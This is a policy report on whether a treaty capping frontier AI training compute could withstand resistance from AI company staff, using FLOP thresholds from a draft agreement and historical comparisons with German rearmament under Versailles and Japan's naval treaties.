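# Whether an international cap on frontier AI training could survive opposition from the people who build AI

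## What a cap on AI training would be, and how staff could undermine it

Several proposals for an international agreement on AI rest on a training cap, a rule that nobody may train an AI system with more than a set amount of computation. Supporters of a cap fear that companies will otherwise build systems that people cannot control. They want governments to halt the growth of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, until researchers know how to make such systems safe.

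States would sign the agreement, but it would stop the work of researchers and engineers at AI companies. Earlier arms limits affected weapons designers and officers with technical posts in the same way. In this report, "insiders" means the technical staff whose work an agreement limits. They usually understand the forbidden technology better than the diplomats who write the rules, and often better than the inspectors, so a cap they opposed might fail even if every government had signed it in good faith.

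### Computation, chips and clusters

A current AI system is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which start out more or less random. To train it, a computer runs examples through the system, measures how wrong the output is, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The arithmetic is all multiplication and addition. Each operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. As a rule of thumb, engineers estimate the total as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, or a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

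Specialised chips do this arithmetic. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so reaching half the peak speed is a good result. Large training runs need many chips wired closely together in a cluster.

A cap on AI training would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system, even though the worry is about what the system can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), a draft treaty, gives the fullest explanation. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. They write that they would rather limit capabilities directly, but that nobody can confidently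 predict a system's capabilities before it is trained. Computation is a stand-in that a developer can estimate in advance. It also leaves physical traces, since it takes expensive chips, electricity and time.

### The thresholds of the draft agreement

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement forbids training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval and must accept monitoring, and below 10²² anyone may train freely. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, the further training of a finished model, and covers every model that existed before the agreement. The main cap is deliberately lower than the amount of compute developers already use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP, and by the drafters' count between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025.

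A fourth limit requires any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a registered and monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed the limit by accident. The drafters chose it to fit the training thresholds. Sixteen chips, each running at half its peak of 989 trillion operations a second, deliver about 7.9×10¹⁵ FLOP a second and would take 126 million seconds, or four years, to reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The drafters' own figure is two years, because they assume 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. This report uses 5×10²⁶ FLOP, five hundred times the cap, to represent a frontier run.

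| Size of run | 16 H100s, 16-bit numbers | 16 H100s, 8-bit numbers | H100s needed to finish in 90 days (16-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (monitoring starts) | 15 days | 7 days | 3 |
| 10²³ FLOP (post-training limit) | 5 months | 10 weeks | 26 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (the cap) | 4 years | 2 years | 260 |
| 5×10²⁶ FLOP (a frontier run) | 2,000 years | 1,000 years | 130,000 |

A frontier run is therefore out of the question on unregistered hardware. A violator also couldn't easily hide the 130,000 chips needed to complete one in three months. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to find sites with 100,000 H100s without trouble, and probably those with 10,000. They consider detection unclear at 1,000 chips and expect it to be difficult below 100. Enforcement is weakest against runs just over the cap, because these need only about 260 chips for three months (about $8 million worth at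 the 2025 price), and a site that small might not be detected.

The post-training limit looks even weaker. The drafters concede that no one can stop people from using the many powerful models already released openly, but they think preventing large modifications is feasible. Yet sixteen unregistered chips can perform 10²³ FLOP in ten weeks to five months. A few skilled engineers with lawfully owned hardware and an old open model could therefore break the limit within half a year, and the chip register would not reveal it.

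A deeper problem with counting FLOP, which the drafters acknowledge, is that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of a threefold saving every year. If that rate held, a system that takes 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train today would fit under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little under six years. Single inventions can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about a sevenfold saving by itself, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A cap on computation alone would therefore weaken as the researchers it binds found better algorithms.

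### What else the draft requires

For this reason the draft also forbids restricted research, meaning work that would advance frontier AI or defeat verification (the methods one party uses to gain justified confidence that another is complying). The draft estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to such research, which it considers few enough for interviews and whistleblower programmes to help with verification.

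The rest of the agreement is built around tracking chips. Within 120 days of its start, each state gathers its larger clusters into declared facilities and hands over a register, which it then updates at least every 90 days. Inspectors track new chips from the factory to the data centre and check how they are used there. Before any training run above 10²² FLOP, the developer must submit all its code and data, and an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must each approve the run in writing. The run may use only techniques from an approved list. Countries that have not joined can expect to be refused AI chips and the machines that make them. The parties may respond to violations with sanctions and escalate to whatever action would disrupt the project.

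An Executive Council has power over all this and decides by consensus. Its only members at first are the United States and China. A technical body under the Council manages the definitions and thresholds. The body's director can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council confirms it. Either country can therefore block a permanent tightening of the cap, which matters a good deal if algorithms keep improving and the cap has to be lowered every year to stay equally strict.

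Scher and colleagues thought their scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but said the political will to do so did not exist. They also said that countries outside the agreement, or secret state-backed projects in member countries, could make it fail.

### Where governments stand in December 2026

No binding cap on AI training exists. The closest the two leading AI powers have come is an agreement, made in late September 2026, to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed it at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the American agenda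 covered sharing good practice in testing models before release and ways to keep human judgement in command. The two governments had also agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither the agenda nor the channel limits how much training anyone may do.

The messages from Shenzhen were mixed. Euronews' headline was *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement from the talks contains this. On 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what these would be or when talks on them would begin, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*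 (2026). The guardrails could in principle lead to limits, though Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times just before the summit, thought an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

In the United States, the commitments are voluntary. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It has no legal force, and the Associated Press reported it as a promise by the firms to police themselves. On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI went further by calling for limits on systems that could outgrow human understanding. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes these calls and a delay that Anthropic imposed on its own next model. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would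 outlaw superintelligent AI, but it has not become law.

### How insiders can resist a limit

Insiders can oppose a cap in several ways, which call for different defences. The most ordinary is lobbying, in which staff and their employers urge a government to stay out of an agreement, raise the threshold, widen an exemption or leave. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, they could seek many exemptions, because the technical body may authorise runs above the cap for purposes it judges safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars. The body would need expert advice to make those judgements. Governments sometimes respond to lobbying with a side payment, giving opponents money, programmes or permissions in return for their acceptance. If lobbying succeeds completely, the usual result is open withdrawal, in which a state leaves publicly, generally after giving the notice the agreement requires.

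Other insiders would keep to the letter of the rule but work against its purpose by exploiting gaps. A FLOP cap would give them a reason to get more capability out of each operation and to improve systems without training. The draft's definition of frontier methods leaves out techniques such as prompting, which get more from a finished model without changing its parameters. A treaty would also have to define when two runs count as one, or a team could stay under the cap by splitting a large run into smaller ones.

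Secret work, by contrast, breaks the rule. In a covert violation, a state hides a breach while claiming to comply. Insiders may also hide their work from their own government. A team with state backing can have guarded buildings and false paperwork, while a team without it has to hide from the local police as well as from foreign intelligence.

Finally, insiders can leave for a country outside the agreement or an employer that ignores it. They take their knowledge with them, but not the chips.

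The same knowledge also lets staff report a breach. An engineer who can tell a forbidden run from a permitted one can alert an inspector, and the draft provides protected channels for doing so. Most insiders will probably do none of these things and simply look for other work. But a project stays secret only if everyone who knows about it keeps quiet, and any one of them could report it.

### The case that a cap would fail

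The pessimistic argument about insiders runs through four premises:

1. The staff will oppose the cap.
2. They have the means to defeat it.
3. Nobody else will see what they are doing in time.
4. Their governments will side with them, or will follow where they lead.

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose predicted that if some governments paused AI development, illegal laboratories would spring up in their countries and rent computing power abroad to escape detection. The least safety-minded researchers would join laboratories in countries outside the pause, perhaps by working remotely. Lawful laboratories would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. Political pressure to lift the pause would grow as rivals outside it caught up.

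*Pause For Thought*, a summary of the same debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, adds that the companies that care most about safety are also the most likely to obey a pause. Without good enforcement against the rest, a pause would mainly hold back the careful companies. The same would be true of individuals. If scrupulous researchers stopped, those who carried on in secret would be the people supporters of the cap least want doing the work.

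These predictions apply only in part to an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues drafted. Belrose thought a worldwide pause very unlikely and drew up the list for a pause in one or more Western countries while the rest of the world carried on. Emigration and rented foreign computers are serious threats to that kind of pause. They are much weaker threats if China and the United States both join, if those two keep chips away from everyone else, and if the chips that outsiders rent remain under inspection. Scher and colleagues believe that the two powers could draw in nearly all other states or hold back the few that refused, but this diplomacy is untested.

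Belrose's remark about hardware is more convincing. By the essay's figures, the computing speed that a given sum buys doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. If that trend continued for another ten years, the same money would buy sixteen times as much speed. Half a million dollars' worth of chips would then pass 10²⁴ FLOP in three months, compared with four years now. A cap meant to last for decades has to cope with purchases this small and cheap, even though they would break the registration rule. The draft proposes tracking chips from the factory and, if necessary, limiting how many the world makes.

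Staff would not necessarily oppose a cap. It would end projects on which many of them have staked their careers, but Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) mentions a stream of warnings from employees who fear that their newest models are becoming too powerful to control. Their employers have not supported a halt. In a legislative proposal published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build it first. He is more worried about rival governments than about his own engineers, but a government that shares his worry has a reason to listen when engineers complain about a cap.

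Most of the argument depends on the premise about governments. Belrose argued that every country stands to gain by refusing to sign, or by signing and continuing in secret. President Trump's public position partly supports this. At the Shenzhen summit, VOA reported, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent said on his return, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead. But their government has not signed a cap. One that had would presumably have come to fear the technology, and might treat defiant engineers as a danger.

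The four premises are also not equally important on every path to failure. If staff persuade their government to withdraw openly, opposition and a willing government are enough, and the quality of inspections makes no difference because nobody has to hide anything. Secrecy matters when the government wants the benefits of membership while its scientists break the rules, or when the scientists act alone. Scientists acting alone lack the state's protection and are the most constrained by the number of chips that training requires. Critics who point to clever engineers and critics who point to ambitious governments are therefore describing different failures, and better detection would help only against the hidden ones.

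No one has yet tried a training cap, so the evidence has to come from limits on other technologies whose insiders had reasons to resist. Four questions draw it out of each case:

- What did the staff want? Some fought a limit, some tolerated it, and some preferred it to the work they had been doing.
- What means did they have, in knowledge, money, equipment and access to those in power?
- What could outsiders see, whether through inspectors, through informers or through national technical means, a state's own satellites, sensors and signals interception?
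- What did their government do: order the breach, look away, give in to pressure, or enforce the limit against its own experts?

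## Germany's hidden rearmament under the Treaty of Versailles, 1919–1935

Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles in June 1919, after losing the First World War. The treaty's arms clauses are the best-known example of a limit that military insiders outlasted. German officers and weapons designers kept their forbidden skills alive, mostly in other countries, and Adolf Hitler's government used those skills when it rearmed openly in 1935. The case supports the pessimistic argument about AI staff less than it first seems to, because the officers had a government that hated the limit almost as much as they did, and the inspectors achieved more than their reputation suggests.

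### The limits and the inspectors

The treaty limited Germany's army, which had numbered more than five million, to 100,000 volunteers. It abolished conscription and the General Staff, and it banned tanks, poison gas, submarines and any air force. The victors wrote these terms without Germany and refused to negotiate when it objected. Tanner (1992), in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, attributes Germany's constant efforts to revise the arms clauses to that refusal.

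Three commissions supervised disarmament, one each for land, sea and air. The president of the largest, the Inter-Allied Military Commission of Control, put its staff at 337 officers and about 700 enlisted men. Its inspectors could go anywhere in Germany as often as they wished. By Tanner's count, they made 33,381 inspections in 39½ working months, or about 28 a day. Germany paid for the three commissions, whose upkeep came to nearly 29 million gold marks according to notes in the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*. Tanner gives a total of more than 38 million by 1924.

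The treaty never defined "war material", so the inspectors had trouble deciding what to look for. Burns and Urquidi (1968), in *Disarmament in Perspective*, quote a British general on the commission who wondered whether the term covered a field kitchen or a lorry. Another general admitted that sporting and military rifles were made with practically the same machinery. Nitrogen compounds could be made into fertiliser or gunpowder.

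The inspectors also met obstruction. German liaison officers, whose job was to help with visits, sometimes failed to appear or insisted on asking their superiors first. Some warned factories that inspectors were coming, according to TribLive's *What arms inspections wrought*. The inspectors found 600 hidden gun barrels in one Saxon plant. They offered informers up to 2.5 per cent of the value of any hidden arms, capped at 10,000 marks. Tanner repeats the commission's claim that it received 20 million denunciations, but this is hard to believe because it amounts to one for every three people in Germany.

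Inspectors who found a breach could not punish it, only report it to a committee of Allied ambassadors in Paris, which passed serious matters on to the heads of government. France at first dominated the military commission's votes. In 1923 the ambassadors changed the commission's voting rule from majority to unanimity, which gave the British officers a veto, and its work slowed considerably. The draft AI agreement's Executive Council would have the same weakness because it decides by consensus.

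### Forbidden work moves abroad

In July 1922 three German shipyards, one of them owned by the arms manufacturer Krupp, set up a submarine design bureau in The Hague with the navy's support. It traded under a Dutch name, Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw, and its chief designer, Hans Techel, had designed Krupp's wartime submarines. The bureau sold designs to Turkey, Finland and Spain, which let German engineers test real boats. Tanner notes that submarine crews also trained abroad, in the Netherlands, Spain and Finland. A small submarine built in Finland in the early 1930s became the prototype for the first submarine class that Germany built after 1935.

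Allied inspectors had come across a hint of this trade in 1920, before the bureau existed, when they found a German firm making submarine conning towers, supposedly for a Dutch customer. The German authorities refused to show them the drawings or stop the work. The inspectors reported a violation, but Burns and Urquidi think the charge was legally weak, because the treaty forbade Germany to build or acquire submarines and said nothing about exporting parts of them. The treaty also did not clearly forbid a German engineer to design a submarine in The Hague, since its drafters had thought carefully about weapons and soldiers but much less about designers.

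Krupp used a similar loophole for artillery. In the early 1920s it acquired about a third of the Swedish arms firm Bofors, paying largely with patents and designs, and sent engineers to Sweden to develop and test guns that it could not make at home. This kept its gun designers in practice and earned it income from work that would otherwise have stopped. Krupp gave up its stake in the mid-1930s, when Sweden was tightening rules on foreign ownership of arms firms and Germany no longer needed the arrangement.

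The army's largest projects were in the Soviet Union, which could host them lawfully because it had not signed the treaty. A state outside an AI treaty might one day host AI researchers in the same way. General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the German army from 1920 to 1926, wanted somewhere to train officers in modern weapons and keep banned industries going. The Soviet government wanted German technology and instructors. According to Johnson's *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration*, Seeckt's staff set up a secret office for Russia in 1921 and began funding aircraft and poison gas factories there the following year. Many of the factories disappointed both sides, but the schools and testing grounds that followed did better.

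The flying school at Lipetsk, about 500 kilometres from Moscow, came under German control in 1925. Pilots trained there on Fokker fighters, and six of the seven aircraft makers left in Germany signed contracts to develop prototypes for testing at the base. Nearly 1,000 German pilots, observers, mechanics and engineers lived there at some point, according to *Sowing the Wind*, an earlier essay by Johnson in War on the Rocks. Far fewer qualified as aircrew. Helm Speidel, a German officer involved in the programme, later put the total at about 120 fighter pilots and 100 observers.

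The tank school, code-named Kama, was near Kazan. Johnson dates its opening to 1927, though regular courses began only in 1929. More than 200 German and Soviet students learned to drive, command and maintain tanks there, while Krupp, Daimler and Rheinmetall sent engineers to work on new models. From 1926 the two armies also tested ways of spraying poison gas from aircraft. The German chemists travelled as employees of a company that supposedly dealt in farm products.

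These are small numbers for a country that had recently fielded millions of soldiers, but the trainees later taught others. According to an essay republished by Brewminate, 22 men from Lipetsk became senior air force generals, and 17 Kama students commanded at least a division in the Second World War. Few other German officers had any experience with aircraft or tanks. A country can apparently preserve a technical skill with a few hundred people, provided they have equipment to practise on.

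Some insiders stayed at home and worked within the rules. The treaty limited Germany's new armoured ships to 10,000 tons but, as Tanner points out, set no limit on the calibre of their guns. German designers saved weight with new construction methods and produced the "pocket battleship", which was fast for its size and heavily armed. The British worried about it but did nothing to stop it.

### How much the government knew

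The army began dealing with Moscow before any German cabinet had approved it. Seeckt's first envoy, the former Turkish minister Enver Pasha, set out in 1919 with secret German papers and crash-landed in Lithuania, where a junior German officer broke him out of custody. He reached Moscow the next year. The army paid for much of the later work with funds it hid from the government, and Tanner agrees that officers did not tell politicians how far the collaboration went.

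War on the Rocks calls the government of 1926 "largely ignorant" of the army's work in the Soviet Union. That may be true of many ministers then in office, but some of their predecessors had known a good deal. Joseph Wirth, finance minister until October 1921 and chancellor from May 1921 to November 1922, had helped Seeckt find the money. Gustav Stresemann, foreign minister from 1923 to 1929 and a Nobel Peace Prize winner, later approved renewing and expanding the Soviet programme. In October 1928 the cabinet of Hermann Müller, a Social Democrat, approved a secret armament plan for the army and took a share of responsibility for it.

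The officers acted first, and the politicians later joined them and took over. Almost no German party accepted the treaty as just, so the army was not dragging an unwilling state into rearmament. Ministers disagreed with Seeckt mainly about the risk of getting caught and who should be in charge. They also needed him, because the young republic had relied on the army to put down several revolts. Johnson argues that the army used this bargain to pursue its own aims with little civilian oversight.

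The engineers had less freedom than the generals. Techel's bureau depended on the navy and his old employers, and the engineers at Kama worked for firms the army had recruited. Without official money and protection, they would have had nowhere to use their skills. The German case is therefore good evidence that insiders can begin a violation, but much weaker evidence that they can sustain one against a government determined to stop them.

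### Three exposures

Secrecy failed repeatedly, and in the three most important cases it failed because of money. The aircraft maker Junkers had lost heavily on a factory it ran for the German army outside Moscow. Its owner, Hugo Junkers, gave details of the German programme to members of the Reichstag, Germany's parliament. On 3 December 1926 the Manchester Guardian reported that Soviet plants had been shipping munitions to the German army. Tanner says German Social Democrats had passed the story to the newspaper.

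On 16 December the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann told the Reichstag about the secret work, and deputies on the right called him a traitor. Scheidemann had himself opposed the treaty, resigning as head of government in 1919 rather than accept it. He objected to an army that ran its own foreign policy and associated with enemies of the republic. The government lost a vote of confidence the next day, but the coalition that replaced it in January was further to the right and kept Otto Gessler as defence minister. Work in the Soviet Union paused briefly, then resumed and grew, and the main expansion of Lipetsk came after the scandal.

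The second exposure came in August 1927, when a business journalist at the Berliner Tageblatt traced the support for Phoebus, a film company in serious financial trouble, back to the navy. Captain Walter Lohmann managed secret naval funds that paid for fast motorboats, seaplanes and submarine work. He also invested in businesses, including Phoebus, that he hoped would earn money or provide cover. The losses came to about 26 million marks. Gessler resigned in January 1928, and the head of the navy left later that year, but nobody prosecuted Lohmann. The government publicly treated the affair as one officer's bad investments, while ministers privately demanded closer control of the secret budgets. That control made the violations better run and harder to blame on the armed forces alone.

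The third case began in March 1929, when Carl von Ossietzky, editor of the weekly Die Weltbühne, published an article by the aviation writer Walter Kreiser on the army's hidden funding of military aircraft. Although Kreiser had drawn partly on the printed minutes of a Reichstag budget committee, the country's highest court tried both men in closed session and, in November 1931, sentenced each to eighteen months in prison for betraying military secrets. Kreiser fled to France. Ossietzky stayed, entered prison in May 1932 and was released under an amnesty that December. The Nazis arrested him two months later and sent him to concentration camps. He received the 1935 Nobel Peace Prize while in their custody and died in 1938.

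Ossietzky argued that a state can have no legitimate secret in breaking its own law, but this defence had little chance. The same court had ruled in 1928, in a case against two other pacifist journalists, that a citizen owed loyalty to Germany even when it was violating the treaty. Since the treaty was part of German law, the court was in effect punishing people for reporting crimes. Scheidemann could speak because he was a member of parliament, but an engineer at Lipetsk who thought of writing to the inspectors faced the same danger as the journalists, the kind that modern whistleblower protection is supposed to remove.

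### Why exposure changed so little

The Allies passed up a good chance to act in December 1926. On 12 December, nine days after the Manchester Guardian's report, they signed the protocol under which the control commission would leave Germany. It left on 31 January 1927. A year earlier, the British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, had told the House of Commons that the commission would withdraw once it had brought its task to a satisfactory conclusion (Hansard, 1926).

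The Allies' view of Germany had changed. In the Locarno treaties of December 1925, Germany accepted its western borders, and by 1927 Britain saw it as a possible partner. John Morgan, a British general on the commission, described the inspectors' withdrawal as a concession made to secure Locarno. France still expected to fight Germany again but lacked the strength to enforce the Treaty of Versailles alone, and the United States had never ratified it. Tanner adds that the Allies had come to fear a German-Soviet alliance more than German violations. Punishing Germany for working with Moscow might have pushed the two closer together.

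Enforcement had worked in 1921. The Allies threatened that May to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, and by autumn Germany had carried out most of the disarmament terms. But in January 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in a dispute over reparations, without British support. Germans responded with passive resistance, and inspections stopped for nearly two years. After that, few Allied politicians wanted to threaten occupation again, and they had no milder penalty that Germany was likely to fear.

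German voters did not press their government to comply either. Many Germans thought the treaty unjust and believed that people who exposed violations were helping foreign powers. Ministers lost their jobs over the scandals because the army had deceived parliament or wasted money. No large party campaigned for Germany to keep its promise to the Allies.

### Whether the inspectors failed

According to War on the Rocks, the commission's final report said that Germany "has never disarmed, has never had the intention of disarming". But Marshal Ferdinand Foch, who headed the Allied committee that oversaw the inspectors, announced that Germany had fully complied. Time's *Momentous Transition* reported that Foch knew this was untrue but thought Germany had disarmed enough to make France safe.

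Time's judgement fits the physical evidence quite well. Tanner reproduces figures published in May 1922 that list 5.9 million rifles, 104,000 machine guns and more than 13,000 aircraft as destroyed. Some of these totals are uncertain, because Germany disposed of many weapons before the inspectors arrived. In a general inspection after the Ruhr crisis, the commission made over 2,000 visits in five months and found that Germany had complied with 95 per cent of the terms. Burns and Urquidi report that, judging by captured German documents, inspectors uncovered every significant breach of 1920–22, but they warn that people who violate treaties may not leave documents for historians.

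Tomeki reports that Richard Shuster, in his history of the inspections, concludes that the inspectors destroyed Germany's ability to threaten European security. Johnson, however, notes that by 1932 Germany had dozens of aircraft prototypes, new tank designs, officers who knew how to use them and plans to expand quickly to 21 divisions, three times the number of infantry divisions the treaty allowed. Tanner's assessment lies between the two. He argues that even if Germany had mobilised all the illegally trained men, they would not have matched France's active army, and they had no heavy weapons. He considers the continued design and testing of weapons more serious.

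Shuster and Johnson can both be right, because the inspectors removed weapons but left the ability to design them largely intact. They could close an arms factory in Essen but had no authority in Lipetsk or The Hague. It is harder to say how much delay they caused after 1927. Germany held back from mass production for six more years with no inspectors in the country, so shortage of money and fear of its neighbours must have played a part. Inspectors under a training cap would also find it much easier to count chips in data centres than to stop researchers from learning how to use fewer.

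The preserved knowledge mattered most once Germany began rearming openly. In March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany had an air force and was bringing back conscription. On 18 June Britain accepted a new German navy in a separate agreement. According to the U.S. State Department's *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*, the agreement allowed Germany 35 per cent of British naval strength overall and up to 45 per cent in submarines. Germany commissioned its first new submarine eleven days after the agreement.

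## The naval limits of 1922–1936 and the Japanese naval staff

Japan's government negotiated and signed limits on its navy in 1922 and 1930 and defended them against its own admirals, whereas Germany's government never accepted the limit forced on it. In *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, Asada (1993) finds the strongest opposition in the Naval General Staff, which planned for war. The Navy Ministry, which ran the service and dealt with the cabinet, generally supported the limits. The opponents lost in 1922 and 1930 but then gained control of the navy, and Japan openly left the treaties.

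### The limits of 1922

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. It limited the total tonnage of each country's capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain were allowed 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3, according to the text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Aircraft carriers had their own totals in the same ratio. The United States, Britain and Japan also agreed not to strengthen their bases on many Pacific islands, including American bases in the Philippines and Guam. Japan kept ten capital ships and abandoned fourteen that were unfinished or only planned, according to Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the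 Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy*.

Japanese planners had wanted 70 per cent of American strength since 1907, and the treaty gave them 60. They assumed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed about one and a half times the defender's strength. The Americans would have 1.43 times the strength of a Japanese fleet at 70 per cent, which was too little, but 1.67 times the strength of one at 60 per cent, which was enough. American officers made similar calculations, so no ratio could have satisfied both staffs. In 1927, Rear-Admiral Hilary Jones told Japanese delegates that 60 per cent was already generous and that 70 would destroy the naval balance.

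### Two admirals named Katō

Japan's chief delegate at Washington was the navy minister, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō. He believed that Japan could not afford a building race with a much richer country and that avoiding war with America was the essence of national defence. He accepted 60 per cent in return for the freeze on American bases.

His chief naval adviser, Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji, drew the opposite conclusion from American wealth. Because the United States could build a fleet quickly once war began, he thought Japan needed a large one beforehand. *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, eds., 1994) describes how he had a telegraph officer send his objections to Tokyo without telling the minister, who had already obtained the government's approval through a separate channel. On the day Japan accepted the ratio, Katō Kanji shouted in tears that his war with America started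 now.

The minister foresaw more trouble of this kind. He wanted to let civilians head the Navy Ministry and put the Naval General Staff firmly under the minister's authority. He became prime minister in June 1922 but died in August 1923 with neither reform in place. Earlier that year the army and navy staffs had rewritten Japan's defence policy, naming the United States as the chief enemy and calling a clash inevitable. They consulted him only after agreeing on it between themselves.

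The treaty also damaged careers. The navy cut its personnel, and the Naval Academy's entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the one before. Three of the young officers involved in the 1932 assassination of a prime minister came from classes affected by these cuts.

### Effort moves to smaller ships

The Washington Treaty limited surface warships other than capital ships and aircraft carriers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit how many a country could build. Navies responded by building cruisers up to both limits. The Japanese staff came to regard these heavy cruisers as "semi-capital ships" and assigned them to wear down the American fleet as it crossed the Pacific. Rear-Admiral Suetsugu Nobumasa, an ally of Katō Kanji, worked out a similar role for large, fast submarines.

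By Katō Kanji's count, Japan had 74 per cent of American strength in the smaller types of warship by 1930, and more than 80 per cent in heavy cruisers. The treaties still held it to 60 per cent in battleships, the capped category. According to Goldstein and Maurer, the political scientist Hedley Bull later cited the naval treaties to warn American and Soviet negotiators that limits on one weapon stimulate work on others. Similarly, a cap on computation alone would encourage work on better algorithms.

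The navy also tried to make up for its shortage of ships with training. As commander of the Combined Fleet, Katō Kanji ordered relentless night exercises, and in August 1927 two collisions involving four cruisers caused 120 casualties. Afterwards, he told his commanders to train even harder.

The limits on aircraft carriers also had a gap. The Washington Treaty counted only carriers above 10,000 tons, so Japan designed a smaller one, the Ryūjō, and laid it down in 1929. The London Treaty of 1930 closed this gap by counting any carrier "whatever its displacement" (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). To save money, the Washington Treaty also let each country convert into carriers two capital ships that it would otherwise have scrapped. Japan converted the Akagi and the Kaga, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

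### The cabinet wins in 1930

The 1927 Geneva conference failed to limit the smaller ships, mainly because Britain and the United States disagreed about cruisers. Before the next conference, in London, the Japanese navy settled on three demands: 70 per cent of American tonnage overall, 70 per cent in heavy cruisers, and 78,000 tons of submarines. On 13 March 1930 the Japanese delegate Matsudaira Tsuneo and the American senator David Reed reached a compromise that became the basis of the London Treaty.

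| Type of ship | United States (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan's share | Japanese navy's demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 108,400 | 60% | 70% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 100,450 | 70% | none separately |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% | none separately |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% | 78,000 tons |
| Total | 526,200 | 367,050 | 69.75% | 70% |

The overall total was only about 1,300 tons short of the navy's demand, less than the tonnage of one modern destroyer. The United States promised to delay three heavy cruisers, which would keep Japan slightly above 70 per cent in that category until 1936. But the staff cared most about heavy cruisers and submarines. Katō Kanji, by then chief of the Naval General Staff, said the Americans were offering the crust of a pie without the filling. He argued that the shortage of submarines would hamper the capture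 of the Philippines.

The navy had many ways to pressure the government. Goldstein and Maurer report that the navy's codebreakers read secret telegrams sent home by the chief delegate, the civilian Wakatsuki Reijirō. Naval advisers in London sent dissenting messages to Tokyo. Katō Kanji asked one of these advisers for more telegrams about "Anglo-American oppression", which he expected to stir up the public and force the government to take a harder line. On 19 March he spent more than an hour telling Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi that he was absolutely opposed to the compromise.

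On 25 March Hamaguchi told the vice-minister of the navy that his decision would stand even if it cost him his office or his life. Two days later Emperor Hirohito urged him to conclude the treaty quickly. Navy Minister Takarabe Takeshi, who was in London as a delegate, had signed a telegram on 14 March recommending acceptance, but he withdrew his support in another that arrived on 26 March. The cabinet's final instructions to accept reached London on 1 April, and the delegates signed the treaty on 22 April.

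### The right of supreme command

The staff then challenged the cabinet's right to sign. Under Japan's constitution, the emperor commanded the army and navy and decided their size. The cabinet held that the size of the fleet was a political and budgetary matter on which ministers advised the emperor. According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, the treaty's opponents in the navy claimed that the cabinet had violated the emperor's right of supreme command by overriding his chief of staff. If this claim had prevailed, the staff would have had a veto over every arms treaty.

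The main opposition party, the Seiyūkai, took up the claim to attack the government. The National Diet Library's *Diagram of the various factions favoring / opposing the conclusion* lists the party's leader, Inukai Tsuyoshi, among the politicians opposed to the treaty. Hamaguchi had the support of public opinion and of Saionji Kinmochi, the last of Japan's elder statesmen. He won in parliament and pressed the Privy Council, which advised the emperor on treaties, to consider this one. Japan ratified the treaty on 2 October 1930.

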